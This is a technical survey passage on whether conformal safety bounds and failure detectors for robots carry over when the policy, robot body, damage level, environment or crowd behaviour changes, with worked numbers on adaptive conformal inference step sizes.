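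Changing the robot often means changing the policy too. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that policies such as π0, which learn from many robots, still need additional data to adapt to a new robot's body and controller. Adapting the policy in this way produces a new policy.

### A new policy on the same arm

Singh and colleagues repeated their grocery experiment with a second policy, π0-FAST. When they ran the whole procedure on the new policy's data, the bound held in 84% of splits, close to the 86% for the original policy, OpenVLA-OFT. It held in only 42% when they applied the violation predictor trained on OpenVLA-OFT directly to π0-FAST's movements.

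The paper doesn't state whether the threshold was reset for the 42% test, and the diagnosis depends on it. If the old threshold was kept, the predictor might still rank π0-FAST's movements well, and a new threshold alone might fix most of the problem. If the threshold was reset, the calibration rule would still have limited the joint rate, so 42% would mean the score had lost much of its information about danger, and the engineer would have to retrain the predictor as well as recalibrate it.

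Singh and colleagues conclude that the predictor learns dangers specific to one policy, and that every new policy needs its own calibration. This fits the predictor's design, since the policy's original proposal is one of its inputs.

The safety criterion may also need revisiting. The paper lists typical peak forces for each policy, measured as the 99th percentile. The forces for π0-FAST are higher for all ten objects. For example, they are 313 newtons instead of 250 for butter (25% more) and 84 instead of 71 for tomato sauce (18% more). With the same 10-newton allowance, the limit for butter rises from 260 newtons to 323. It is unclear where the π0-FAST forces came from, because the expert demonstrations behind the original limits don't depend on the policy.

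If the force limits change with the policy, the bound no longer refers to the same violations. Squeezing the butter with 300 newtons would be a violation under OpenVLA-OFT but normal handling under π0-FAST, whose typical peaks for butter and tomato sauce would exceed the old limits. The 84% therefore doesn't show that the new policy is as gentle as the old one. An engineer who changes the policy has to decide how much force the objects can bear before recalibrating.

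### Monitors that depend on the policy

Some failure detectors use a policy's internal features, which makes them especially vulnerable to a change of policy. In *Tri-Info*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on π0's rollouts in LIBERO and applied them, with their thresholds unchanged, to the newer policy π0.5 in the same benchmark. One of them, *SAFE*, had a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a detector that always or never raises an alarm. A version of *SAFE* trained on π0.5 reached 89%.

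Compressing both policies' features to seven numbers raised *SAFE* to 81%, but a detector called FIPER stayed at 50% balanced accuracy, even though its scores after compression ranked a failed rollout above a successful one 77% of the time. Yang and colleagues explain that the level of the scores had shifted, as it can on a new task.

Their own detector uses three statistics: how varied the recent actions are, how well each action predicts the next, and how closely the actions match the changes that follow them. It reached 90% after the change of policy. The comparison is a little generous to the detector, because its compression step is refitted to unlabelled rollouts from the new policy. The detector also had no formal guarantee that could carry over, because its threshold came from the same successful rollouts that trained it.

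A monitor can also work without the policy's internals. The one in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses only camera images and proposed actions. Calibrated on OpenVLA and moved to π0, it had a balanced accuracy of 82%, compared with 87% when calibrated on π0. Calibrated on π0 and moved to OpenVLA, it had 68%, compared with 77% when calibrated on OpenVLA, so the sum of its false-alarm and missed-failure rates rose from 46% to 65%. Liu and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate separately after the transfer, so it's unclear whether the threshold still met its target. *ActProbe* (2026) tests only how well a detector still ranks failures above successes on a new policy. A detector trained on GR00T and applied to π0.5 ranked them correctly 58–70% of the time, depending on the type of task.

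Sometimes the new policy needs a different kind of monitor. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, used the SafeContract monitoring toolkit to compare three policies in simulation. VQ-BeT chooses among a learned set of discrete motions, Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a smooth trajectory, and ACT produces actions in short sequences. The table shows how often each monitor ranked a failed episode above a successful one. Reversals are changes in the sign of an action, and jerk is how quickly the acceleration changes.

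| Monitor | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 93% | 79% | 91% |
| Jerk | 88% | 41% | 69% |
| Speed-limit violations | 69% | 41% | 52% |

VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy succeeded in 57% and 58% of episodes on the same block-pushing task. VQ-BeT tended to fail with jerky, oscillating movements because it jumps between discrete motions. Diffusion Policy failed more smoothly and sometimes stalled. Jerk therefore predicted failure for VQ-BeT but was no better than chance for Diffusion Policy. ACT controlled a two-armed robot on another task, so its column reflects changes in both policy and robot body.

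Recalibrating the jerk monitor for Diffusion Policy would restore its limit on false alarms, but it would still flag failed runs about as rarely as successful ones. Reversals worked for all three policies, though Gupta didn't test whether a threshold calibrated on one policy would hold for another.

### Why many rollouts on one robot are not enough

Robots of the same model can differ, and each robot changes as it ages. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a failure detector for two-armed robots, warns that the detector's guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment because hardware wears and sensors drift. A guarantee for a new robot has to account for differences between robots, which cannot be estimated from even a thousand rollouts on one machine.

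Suppose each rollout's score is the sum of two parts: an offset that belongs to the robot, and random variation between its rollouts. Let both parts follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. An engineer runs one robot until its 95th percentile is known exactly and sets the threshold there, 1.645 above that robot's offset. The difference between a second robot's score and the first robot's offset has variance 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Averaged over pairs of robots, the chance that the second robot's score exceeds the threshold is

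1 − Φ(1.645/√3) = 17%,

more than three times the 5% target. Further rollouts on the first robot would not change this.

The rank argument fails because rollouts from one robot resemble each other more than they resemble another robot's. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) instead assumes hierarchical exchangeability, which here means that reordering the robots, or the rollouts within a robot, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The paper's example is pupils in classrooms rather than rollouts on robots. With K calibration robots, each robot gets a total weight of 1/(K+1), shared equally among its rollouts. The new robot gets the remaining 1/(K+1), and the method treats its score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1−α, and coverage for a rollout on a new robot is then at least 1−α.

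A finite threshold requires K/(K+1) to be at least 1−α, where K is the number of robots. A 5% target therefore requires at least 19 robots, and a 1% target at least 99, however many rollouts each robot runs.

The guarantee averages over robots, as the pooled guarantee averaged over tasks. In the example above, calibrating on very many robots would put the threshold at about 2.33 and give an average error rate of 5%. A robot whose offset is two standard deviations above the mean would still exceed the threshold in 37% of its rollouts.

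An engineer can usually run a few rollouts on the new robot first. Lee and colleagues' method can't use them, because a robot with a fixed, small number of rollouts is no longer interchangeable with the others. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) make the robots interchangeable again in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*. They remove one calibration robot at random, treat the new robot as if it will eventually have as many rollouts as the removed one, and give each missing rollout an infinite score. They use half of the new robot's actual rollouts to adjust the prediction model to it and add the other half to the calibration data.

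This barely reduces the number of robots needed. If every calibration robot has 50 rollouts and the new one has 10, the minimum for a 5% target falls from 19 robots to 18. But the predictions fit the new robot better, which can make the predicted sets smaller.

### Damaged robots

Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, also treat each robot as one calibration case. They simulated two populations of damaged robots, one of Unitree's four-legged Go2 and one of its H1 humanoid. Each robot had up to three weakened leg joints, and most also carried extra weight or had less grip under their feet. For each type of robot, they used 200 robots to fit the predictors, 100 to calibrate and 100 to test, and averaged the results over 20 ways of dividing the 300 non-test robots between fitting and calibration.

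A damaged robot first makes two short probe walks over terrain that is unlikely to make it fall. It records its time, energy use, changes in speed and pitch, and how often its motors reach their limits. A planner then uses these measurements to choose one of three routes for each mission or to decline the mission. The direct route has three hazardous stretches, the mixed route has one, and the long detour has none. A route counts as infeasible if its chance of success, calculated from recorded runs on each stretch, is below 70%.

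Two well-chosen probes improved predictions of which stretches of hazardous terrain a damaged robot could cross. A model of nearly undamaged Go2 robots ranked a stretch the damaged robot could cross above one it couldn't 60% of the time, compared with 67% for population averages and 87% for the two probes. Testing every hazard four times also gave 87%, but it took 36 runs and caused about 17 falls per robot.

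The study compares three main kinds of planner. The "capability contract" predicts the chance of success on each terrain and multiplies these chances along a route. The route-outcome model directly predicts whether a whole route is feasible. The decision policy learns which option the best planner would choose, without predicting the outcomes of the other options.

For each calibration robot, the loss is the share of missions on which the planner chooses an infeasible route. Declined missions count as zero, so this is again a joint rate. Each robot contributes one number, however many missions it faces. With 100 robots, the rule permits an average loss of 4.05% at a 5% target but only 1.02% at a 2% target, where the finite-sample correction takes up about half of the target.

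The planner becomes more cautious by requiring a larger safety margin before it accepts a route. But a larger margin can make it switch from a feasible route to an infeasible one that it wrongly rates as safer, so the loss isn't monotone. Iqbal and Kumar replace each robot's loss at a given margin with the highest loss at that margin or any larger one. The replacement never rises as the margin grows and is never below the real loss, so the standard proof applies, though the planner ends up somewhat more cautious.

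They also add a guard that declines a mission when the robot's probe results are too unfamiliar. Declining counts as zero loss, so the guard can't break the bound.

The severe test used 80 more Go2 robots whose damage exceeded the calibrated range in one respect. Some had four or five weak joints instead of at most three. Others had joints with only 10–25% of normal strength, heavier loads, or more slippery feet. The table gives the results at a 5% target. The last column divides the infeasible choices by the share of missions attempted.

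| Planner | Damage | Infeasible choices, all missions | Declined missions | Infeasible choices, attempted missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability contract | Calibrated range | 2.8% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Capability contract | More severe | 3.5% | 46.6% | 6.6% |
| Route-outcome model | Calibrated range | 2.8% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Route-outcome model | More severe | 4.4% | 44.8% | 8.0% |
| Decision policy | Calibrated range | 3.5% | 31.8% | 5.1% |
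| Decision policy | More severe | 3.5% | 60.5% | 8.9% |

All three planners kept infeasible choices below 5% of missions on the severely damaged robots. Those robots were not exchangeable with the calibration robots, so the guarantee does not cover this result, as Iqbal and Kumar state. The planners stayed below the limit largely by declining missions. For the capability contract, declined missions rose from 7.7% to 46.6%, and the share of infeasible routes among attempted missions still more than doubled.

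Some of the refusals were probably correct, since a robot with five weak joints can complete fewer routes. The results combine these with refusals by the guard, so they don't show how much useful work the planners gave up unnecessarily.

This is still a better failure than that of the grocery arm, which executed more movements when the noise exceeded its calibrated range. The difference may be because the probes measured the damaged body directly, so the planners had evidence that something was wrong. Damage that the two probes don't detect could produce the opposite result.

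Even within the calibrated range, aiming for the 5% target meant declining many humanoid missions. The capability contract declined 36% of H1 missions, and the decision policy declined 57%. The bound applies only to the choice of route, not to falls. The study assembled each route from separate recorded runs, so no robot walked a complete one.

### From one robot model to another

Iqbal and Kumar calibrated the Go2 and the H1 separately, so their results apply to new robots of a known model. To test transfer between models directly, researchers would need to apply a threshold calibrated on one robot to a different model, keep the tasks and surroundings the same, and count how often the bound failed. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, and the closest ones change several things at once.

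Some thresholds make no physical sense on another body. *CrossBFM* (2026) describes training tasks that reward the G1 humanoid for raising an arm to at least one metre, which is impossible for a robot 0.66 metres tall. The method converts the threshold by matching percentiles. If 80% of the G1's recorded arm heights lie below the old threshold, the new one is the 80th percentile of the other robot's arm heights. This works for rewards but would be a poor way to transfer a safety limit, because a stronger arm would receive a higher force limit just for usually pressing harder, as π0-FAST did with the butter.

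In *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals for Measuring Cross-Dataset Cue Transfer in Human–Robot Interaction Anticipation*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) predicted which passers-by would touch a service robot. They used recordings from two real robots, choosing each threshold on one robot's recordings and applying it to the other's, in both directions. The neural models that used a person's position and apparent size detected at most 17% of the interactions. The thresholds were not conformal, and the site changed along with the robot. A later analysis also found that head pitch, one of the possible cues, had opposite relationships to interaction in the two datasets, and changing the threshold can't correct for this.

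If only a sensor changes, engineers may be able to reuse their old labels. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) uses unlabelled pairs of observations, such as the same scene recorded by the old camera and the new one, to transfer labelled calibration data to the new sensor. It then uses unlabelled data from the new sensor to correct for the remaining mismatch. The method maintained coverage on three image datasets. Reusing labels for a new arm is harder, because pairing its images with the old arm's doesn't show how much force the new arm would apply.

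Yang, Zhang and colleagues came closest to a direct test with robot arms. In two further experiments, they applied the thresholds from the simulated LIBERO arm, unchanged, to a real arm.

| New policy and task on the real arm | Detector | Ranking | Balanced accuracy with the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, block into cup | *SAFE*, compressed features | 86% | 53% |
| π0.5, block into cup | *Tri-Info* | 81% | 70% |
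| ACT, cup onto plate | *SAFE*, compressed features | 79% | 58% |
| ACT, cup onto plate | *Tri-Info* | 89% | 82% |

The compressed version of *SAFE* ranked the real rollouts well, but its old threshold was almost useless. *Tri-Info* did better, although its false-alarm and missed-failure rates added up to 60% in the first experiment and 36% in the second. The robot body and the task changed at the same time as the move from simulation to real hardware, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the new arm.

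## Does a bound calibrated in one environment hold in another?

The experiments that moved a threshold from a simulated arm to a real one changed the task and the hardware as well as the environment. Images of satellites allow a cleaner test, because the target, the network and the task can stay the same while only the appearance of the scene changes. A craft that services a satellite must estimate the satellite's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images. Almost no labelled photographs from orbit exist, so engineers train and calibrate the software on computer renderings, and it first processes real images during the mission.

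*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) measured how moving from rendered images to photographs affects a conformal guarantee. It used SPEED+, a public dataset with 59,960 renderings of a satellite called Tango and photographs of a mock-up under two kinds of light. The 6,740 Lightbox photographs have diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the 2,791 Sunlamp photographs have a direct beam that causes glare and strong reflections. Chenni and colleagues trained a network on 47,966 of the renderings and took the calibration set from the rest.

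### From image regions to a set of poses

The network locates 11 keypoints, which are fixed points on the satellite whose positions on a 3D model are known. For keypoint k, it outputs the most likely location qₖ in the image and a probability pₖ for that location. If the true location is yₖ, the score of the image is

max over k of pₖ‖yₖ − qₖ‖,

the largest error in pixels after weighting each error by the network's confidence. Confident mistakes therefore give the highest scores.

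Calibration produces a threshold τ in the usual way. If the score is at most τ, every true keypoint lies within a disk of radius τ/pₖ pixels around its predicted location. The disk is wider where the network is less confident.

The next step turns the disks into a set of poses, using a method Heng Yang and Marco Pavone developed for object pose estimation in general. A pose belongs to the set if all 11 keypoints would land inside their disks when the camera views the satellite in that pose. The true pose is in the set exactly when the true keypoints are in the disks, so a 90% guarantee for the disks is also a 90% guarantee for the pose. Because the satellite is rigid, there may be no pose that fits all 11 disks, in which case the set is empty.

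### One shift, four target levels

The table shows how often the set contained the true pose when the threshold came from ordinary renderings.

| Target coverage | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% |

With the same network and photographs, the bound failed almost completely at the 70% target, but an engineer who tested only the 95% target would conclude that it had carried over.

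This happens because of where the thresholds fall among the new scores. The network's errors on most photographs were moderately larger than on a typical rendering. The range between the 70% and 90% thresholds contains 20% of the scores from renderings but 70% of the scores from Lightbox photographs. A threshold below this range therefore excludes nearly all the photographs, and one above it excludes very few. The total variation distance between the old scores and the new Sunlamp scores is at least 0.68, so the bound based on that distance would guarantee at most about 27% coverage at the 95% target. Actual coverage was 96.8%.

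### Silent and flagged failures

An empty set signals to the craft that the estimate is unreliable. If the set contains some poses but not the true one, the craft gets no such signal, which Chenni and colleagues call a silent failure. The table shows each type of failure as a share of all photographs.

| Target coverage | Lightbox, empty set | Lightbox, silent failure | Sunlamp, empty set | Sunlamp, silent failure |
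|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.6% | 8.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 80% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| 70% | 46.1% | 43.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

On Sunlamp, silent failures fell from 40.9% to 26.0% between the last two rows only because the disks had become so small that most sets were empty. Among the non-empty sets, the share without the true pose rose from 79% to 94%. This share is the relevant risk for a spacecraft that acts on every non-empty set, just as the violation rate among executed movements is the relevant risk for a person beside the grocery arm.

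On Lightbox, coverage was almost ten percentage points below the 90% target. Empty sets accounted for much of this shortfall, and only 9% of the non-empty sets excluded the true pose.

Empty sets can also indicate bad calibration without any labels. An empty set can't contain the true pose, so with valid calibration at a 90% target, at most 10% of sets should be empty on average. The share of empty sets exceeded its limit in all six cases in the table. Individual silent failures can't be recognised, but a long enough run of images would have shown that the calibration was wrong.

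Methods that predict a region of fixed size never return an empty one, so their failures give no such warning. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, tested a simpler network of this kind on the same photographs. The network predicts the orientation directly, and calibration adds a fixed error margin, which was about 0.5 radians (30 degrees) for a 90% target. Coverage was 21–38% on Lightbox and 9–15% on Sunlamp, far below what Chenni and colleagues found at the same target. To restore 90% coverage on Sunlamp, the margin would have to grow to about 2.8 radians, which would include 78% of all possible orientations.

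Dolgov also tested versions of the network that kept their general-purpose image features and trained only the final layers. Their coverage on Sunlamp was 53–71%. They lost less coverage because their predictions were nearly useless from the start, with margins that included about half of all orientations.

### Recalibrating on restyled images

Dolgov points out that two standard repairs do not suit this problem. Reweighting requires the renderings and photographs to overlap, and they barely do. Methods that adjust the threshold after each observed error need the true pose, which is unavailable in orbit. Dolgov also tried adjusting the network's internal normalisation to unlabelled photographs. This made the predictions more accurate, but coverage rose only to 24–40% on Lightbox and 11–20% on Sunlamp, because the margin was still computed from the renderings.

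Chenni and colleagues change the calibration images instead. An image-translation model redraws each rendering in the style of the photographs, with noise, glare and darker surfaces, but keeps the satellite's outline in place, so the known pose still applies. The engineer runs the unchanged network on the redrawn images and computes the threshold from their scores. This requires no labelled photographs, only unlabelled ones to train the translation model. Chenni and colleagues trained separate translation models for Lightbox and Sunlamp and compared two designs, CycleGAN and DUNIT, which gave nearly the same coverage.

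At the 90% target, coverage rose to about 94% on Lightbox and 92–93% on Sunlamp. Silent failures made up at most 3.3% of the photographs at any target level in the table above. However, the regions became much larger. On example photographs at the 90% target, the median disk radius increased from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. Chenni and colleagues average the poses in the set to get a single estimate, and its median position error on Lightbox rose from 2.6 to about 12 centimetres.

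The restyled images produced different scores from the photographs. At a 70% target, coverage was still 92% on Lightbox and 88% on Sunlamp, so the network must have made larger errors on many restyled images than on most real ones. The mismatch happened to be in the safe direction. Chenni and colleagues suggest a moderate target such as 70%, where the average pose is about as accurate as with ordinary calibration and coverage remains high. But they needed labels for the photographs to measure that coverage. An engineer without labels has no reason to expect coverage above 70% and can't be sure it will reach even that level.

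The results at the 95% target also show why ordinary calibration seemed to work there. Restyling *lowered* coverage at this level, to 94.5% on Lightbox and 93.7% on Sunlamp with CycleGAN. With the same network and photographs, lower coverage means a lower threshold, so the ordinary renderings must have given the higher one. At the 90% target, the restyled threshold was about eight to ten times the ordinary one, so the ordinary threshold must grow by more than that factor between the 90% and 95% targets. Apparently, the network makes very large errors on roughly one rendering in twenty and the 95% threshold falls among them, which made the disks so large that the bound held on the photographs.

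Calibrating on restyled images does not formally guarantee coverage on real ones. Coverage can fall short by up to the total variation distance between the scores of restyled and real images, and measuring that distance requires labelled photographs. The test was also favourable, as Chenni and colleagues acknowledge. The translation models were trained on the same collections of laboratory photographs later used to test the method. A mission would have to rely on photographs taken beforehand, which might not match the lighting in orbit.

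### Crowds that behave differently

A robot moving among people soon sees where each person went, which is feedback that the craft in orbit lacks. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, used this feedback to keep updating the calibration as the environment changed.

The simulated robot crosses a 12-metre square with 20 pedestrians in it. A forecasting model predicts each pedestrian's next five positions, and adaptive conformal inference puts an error margin around each prediction. The margin aims to contain the true position 90% of the time, widening after a miss and shrinking after a hit. The navigation policy learns by trial and error and receives these margins as inputs. Training also limits how far the robot may intrude into the margins and the space around each person.

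Yao and colleagues trained the policy in one kind of crowd and tested it in others. In one test, a fifth of the pedestrians could move at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. In another, all pedestrians followed a different model of walking behaviour, and in a third they moved in tight groups. The table gives the share of runs with a collision. It also includes a policy that received the margins but was trained without the limit on intrusions, and one that had neither.

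| Crowd | Margins and limit | Margins only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 2.9% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Some people rushing | 12.8% | 23.0% | 25.8% |
| Different walking model | 1.0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Groups | 5.7% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

The full method had the fewest collisions in every crowd. With rushing pedestrians, most of the advantage came from the limit during training. With groups, the margins and the limit contributed about equally. The full method also made journeys longer. In the familiar crowd, the robot took 17.5 seconds on average to reach its goal, compared with 12.9 seconds under the policy with neither the margins nor the limit.

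The new walking model made the crowd easier for every learned policy, so this shift was harmless. The rushing pedestrians, however, made collisions 4.4 times as frequent for the full method and 3.5 times as frequent for the policy without margins. The full method was still much safer, but its collision rate was no more stable in relative terms.

Adaptive conformal inference controls how often the margins contain a pedestrian's true position but does not limit collisions. Yao and colleagues report coverage of 90–92% for the five prediction steps, without separate figures for each crowd. Coverage could have stayed at 90% while collisions quadrupled, because a robot that correctly predicts a fast pedestrian's path may still be too slow to get out of the way.

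The margins can do little when training rests on a wrong assumption about how pedestrians behave. In a further test, Yao and colleagues trained the full method among pedestrians who actively avoided the robot. It collided in 0.9% of runs with such pedestrians and in 49.5% of runs with pedestrians who ignored it. Policies trained among pedestrians who ignored the robot collided in 2.9% of runs with the same kind of pedestrian and in 0.1% of runs with pedestrians who avoided it. Only training in the harsher environment, where pedestrians ignored the robot, worked in both. The team also ran their policy on a real wheeled robot outdoors without further training. They describe safe behaviour in sparse and dense crowds but give no collision rate.

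A bound on dangerous proximity itself needs more than good margins. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, have a robot check each planned path against the current margins before moving. If the path fails, the robot tries a list of fallback movements, such as slowing down or turning, and brakes if none of them passes. Over a long run, the share of moments when the robot is too close to someone is at most

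target rate + share of moments with an untracked pedestrian + share of moments with no certified action,

plus a start-up term that shrinks towards zero. The robot can count the moments when it had no certified action, but not the pedestrians its sensors missed. The bound is also loosest in a dense crowd, where both kinds of moment are likely to be more common.

### Testing a new policy with real-world records

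All of these methods calibrate or train in one environment and rely on the next one being similar enough. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use the simulator only to propose new policies. Their method, Dejavu, uses only real-world records to decide whether to deploy a policy. These records come from an older, safe policy already in use, so the new policy doesn't have to run in the real world before it is approved.

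Dejavu reweights these records with likelihood ratios, as engineers can do for a new mix of tasks. Here each ratio compares how likely the two policies are to choose the recorded action, and the ratios multiply over a run:

weight = product over steps of (new policy's probability of the action / old policy's probability of it).

Cost here is a penalty for unsafe behaviour that counts later steps less. The weighted average of the recorded costs estimates the new policy's cost in the real environment. Dejavu computes an upper confidence limit for this average and deploys the policy if the limit is below the permitted cost. The limit remains valid however often the engineer checks it, so data collection can stop as soon as the policy passes.

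The guarantee covers every policy the system ever deploys. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a 2.5% chance that the first policy was unsafe and a 7.5% chance of ever approving an unsafe replacement. They divided the 7.5% among an unlimited series of tests so that the total never exceeds it. Safety is judged by a policy's expected cost, so individual runs can still go badly. The guarantee holds even with a poor simulator, but the simulator then produces worse candidates, which fail the test or need more data to pass.

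Dejavu replaces the assumption of an accurate simulator with several others. A safe policy must already be operating in the real environment, which rules out a first approach to a satellite. The recorded runs must be independent, and the environment must not change while they are collected. The new policy must stay close to the old one, or the weights can grow very large. If each action is only 10% more likely under the new policy, the weight exceeds 2.7 after 11 steps.

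Tangri and Calliess capped the weights at about 2.7, and their proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap. The average weight should have been 1, but after capping it was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in their three test environments. The cap therefore did cut weights, which makes a new policy look safer than it is. It also means the proof does not strictly cover these experiments. The measured failure rate still stayed within the 10% allowance in all three environments.

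Dejavu also needs a lot of data. In two simulated robot tasks with 1,000 steps per run, it used an average of 8.7 and 9.6 million "real-world" steps over the whole series of tests, or roughly nine thousand runs each. A small grid puzzle took 0.8 million steps. The "real world" in these experiments was a second simulator with altered settings, such as stronger motors, so Dejavu has not yet been tested on an actual robot.

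### Simulation-gap functions

Another line of work tries to measure the gap between two environments and design a controller that tolerates it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, start with a simple mathematical model of a robot and a detailed simulator. For each state x and command u, they look for a number γ(x, u) such that

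|average next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ γ(x, u).

The controller treats the simple model as correct to within the simulation-gap function, γ, and keeps that much extra distance from obstacles.

To estimate γ for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, Sangeerth and colleagues sampled many states and ran every command 1,000 times from each, which took 8.7 hours. An earlier version of the method, in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), treated the simulator as deterministic, and its controller hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller hit none in 1,000.

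The formal guarantee is weaker than this result. It covers only the *average* path, which reaches the target and avoids the obstacles with 95.95% probability. Individual paths can hit the walls on either side of a corridor and still average out to a safe path down the middle. Even for the average path, the proof is incomplete, because it limits the chance of a sampling error for only one state and command at a time. A path passes through many states, and the errors could add up. The 95.95% figure is also doubtful, because putting the paper's printed variance limits into its formula gives about 57%.

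The calculation uses no real-world data, although the paper's title refers to transfer from simulation to reality. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator closely matches the real robot, the same kind of assumption that failed for the satellite images. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) fit γ with a neural network, also using data from detailed simulators. Measuring the gap on real hardware would remove the assumption, but repeating every command 1,000 times from every sampled state is practical only in simulation. Sangeerth and colleagues leave real-world measurement to future work.

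## Why do gradual and abrupt shifts call for different responses?

Engineers had to set the satellite's threshold in advance because nobody could check its errors in orbit. A system that receives the outcome of each case can instead correct its threshold as it runs. How quickly it should do so depends on how quickly conditions change.

"Gradual" can describe how violations increase with the size of a shift or how slowly the shift happens. On the simulated grocery arm, violations rose gradually with the strength of the noise, but an operator could turn the noise up between two movements and raise the violation rate at once. Gripper pads may wear too little to notice from one day to the next, yet be in very different condition after a year. With a fixed threshold, the error rate at any moment depends only on how far conditions have moved. An updating threshold makes the error rate depend on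 how fast they moved as well.

### Updating after every outcome

The best-known updating rule is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which the crowd-navigation robot used for its margins. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from the usual threshold, which sits at level 1−α of the calibration scores. ACI puts it at level 1−αₜ instead and changes αₜ after each case:

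αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errorₜ).

Here errorₜ is 1 after a miss, when the true outcome falls outside the predicted set, and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how much αₜ changes after each case. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095 and every other case raises it by 0.0005. Lowering αₜ raises the threshold. Nineteen cases without a miss cancel one miss, so αₜ holds steady only when 5% of cases are misses.

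The guarantee requires no assumption about the data. Adding up T updates and rearranging gives

number of misses − αT = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, with t = T.

The right-hand side cannot keep growing, because αₜ never leaves the range from −γ to 1+γ. Below 0, the threshold is infinite, so no case can miss and αₜ has to rise. Above 1, the predicted set is empty, so every case misses and αₜ has to fall. Dividing by T gives the bound

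|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (γT).

For T = 1,000 and α = α₁ = 0.05, the bound with γ = 0.01 allows the average error to exceed α by up to 0.096, for an average error of up to 14.6%. With γ = 0.05, the excess is at most 0.02.

This bound is looser than necessary as a limit on extra failures. Its large term, 1−α₁, covers the harmless case where too few misses push αₜ up to its maximum. Too many misses can only lower αₜ from 0.05 to −γ, so the excess miss rate is at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT). Over 1,000 cases, that is 0.006 (six extra misses) for γ = 0.01 and 0.002 (two extra misses) for γ = 0.05.

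### One shift at two speeds

If the spread of the normally distributed forecast errors in the earlier example grows by 25%, the threshold has to rise from 1.96 to 2.45 to keep 95% coverage, so αₜ has to fall from 0.05 to 0.0143. The equation above gives (0.05 − 0.0143)/γ extra misses by the time ACI has settled. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, this is about 7, whether the spread grows overnight or over 1,000 cases.

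The table compares a jump with a steady drift of the same final size. It replaces each random miss with its probability, as Gibbs and Candès do in part of their analysis.

| | Jump | Drift over 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: extra misses in 1,000 cases | 67 | 32 |
| ACI: extra misses until it settles | 7 | 7 |
| ACI: misses in the worst 100 cases | 9.5 | 5.9 |

Right after the jump, 11.7% of cases miss. The rate falls to about 8% after 100 cases and 6% after 200. During the drift, the miss rate never rises much above 5.9%. Someone who cares only about the yearly total can treat the two shifts alike, but a person standing beside the robot in the hour after a jump faces about twice the promised risk.

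### Choosing the step size

Larger steps shorten the recovery. With γ = 0.05, the same equation gives less than one extra miss for either shift, but a single miss moves αₜ from 0.05 to 0.0025 and the threshold from 1.96 to 3.02. A second miss soon afterwards pushes αₜ below zero. The threshold then becomes infinite, and a robot relying on it must refuse everything for the next 18 cases. This also happens when nothing has shifted, because even a valid threshold misses 5% of the time.

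Part of this instability comes from controlling the long-run average so tightly, as *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows. A perfect threshold, with exactly a 5% chance of a miss each time, would produce 50 misses in 1,000 cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. ACI with γ = 0.05 allows at most 52. To stay within that limit, it must depart from the perfect threshold, becoming too cautious after more misses than expected and too lax after fewer. Gui and colleagues prove that a method can keep the average error within order 1/√T of the target on any data and still do as well as ordinary conformal prediction in stable conditions, up to a constant factor. Any faster rate, such as ACI's 1/T, makes the error probability at individual steps less accurate. Their method uses the ordinary threshold and overrides it only when the running average is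 about to leave its limits.

For conditions that keep changing, Gibbs and Candès derived an upper bound on the squared coverage error, which is smallest at about

γ = √(2D),

where D is the average change in the correct αₜ from one case to the next. In the drift above, D is 0.0357/1,000 and the best γ is about 0.008. But a process with one sudden jump of the same size in every 1,000 cases has the same D, so the formula recommends the same γ. A constant step size is a poor compromise for such a process, which calls for large steps just after a jump and very small ones the rest of the time.

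Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, therefore let the step size vary. Their method, DtACI, runs eight copies of ACI with step sizes γ from 0.001 to 0.128. It averages their αₜ values, weighting each copy by how well its values have suited past outcomes, with recent outcomes counting most. Every copy keeps a small minimum weight, so one that performed poorly in calm conditions can quickly dominate the average after an abrupt shift.

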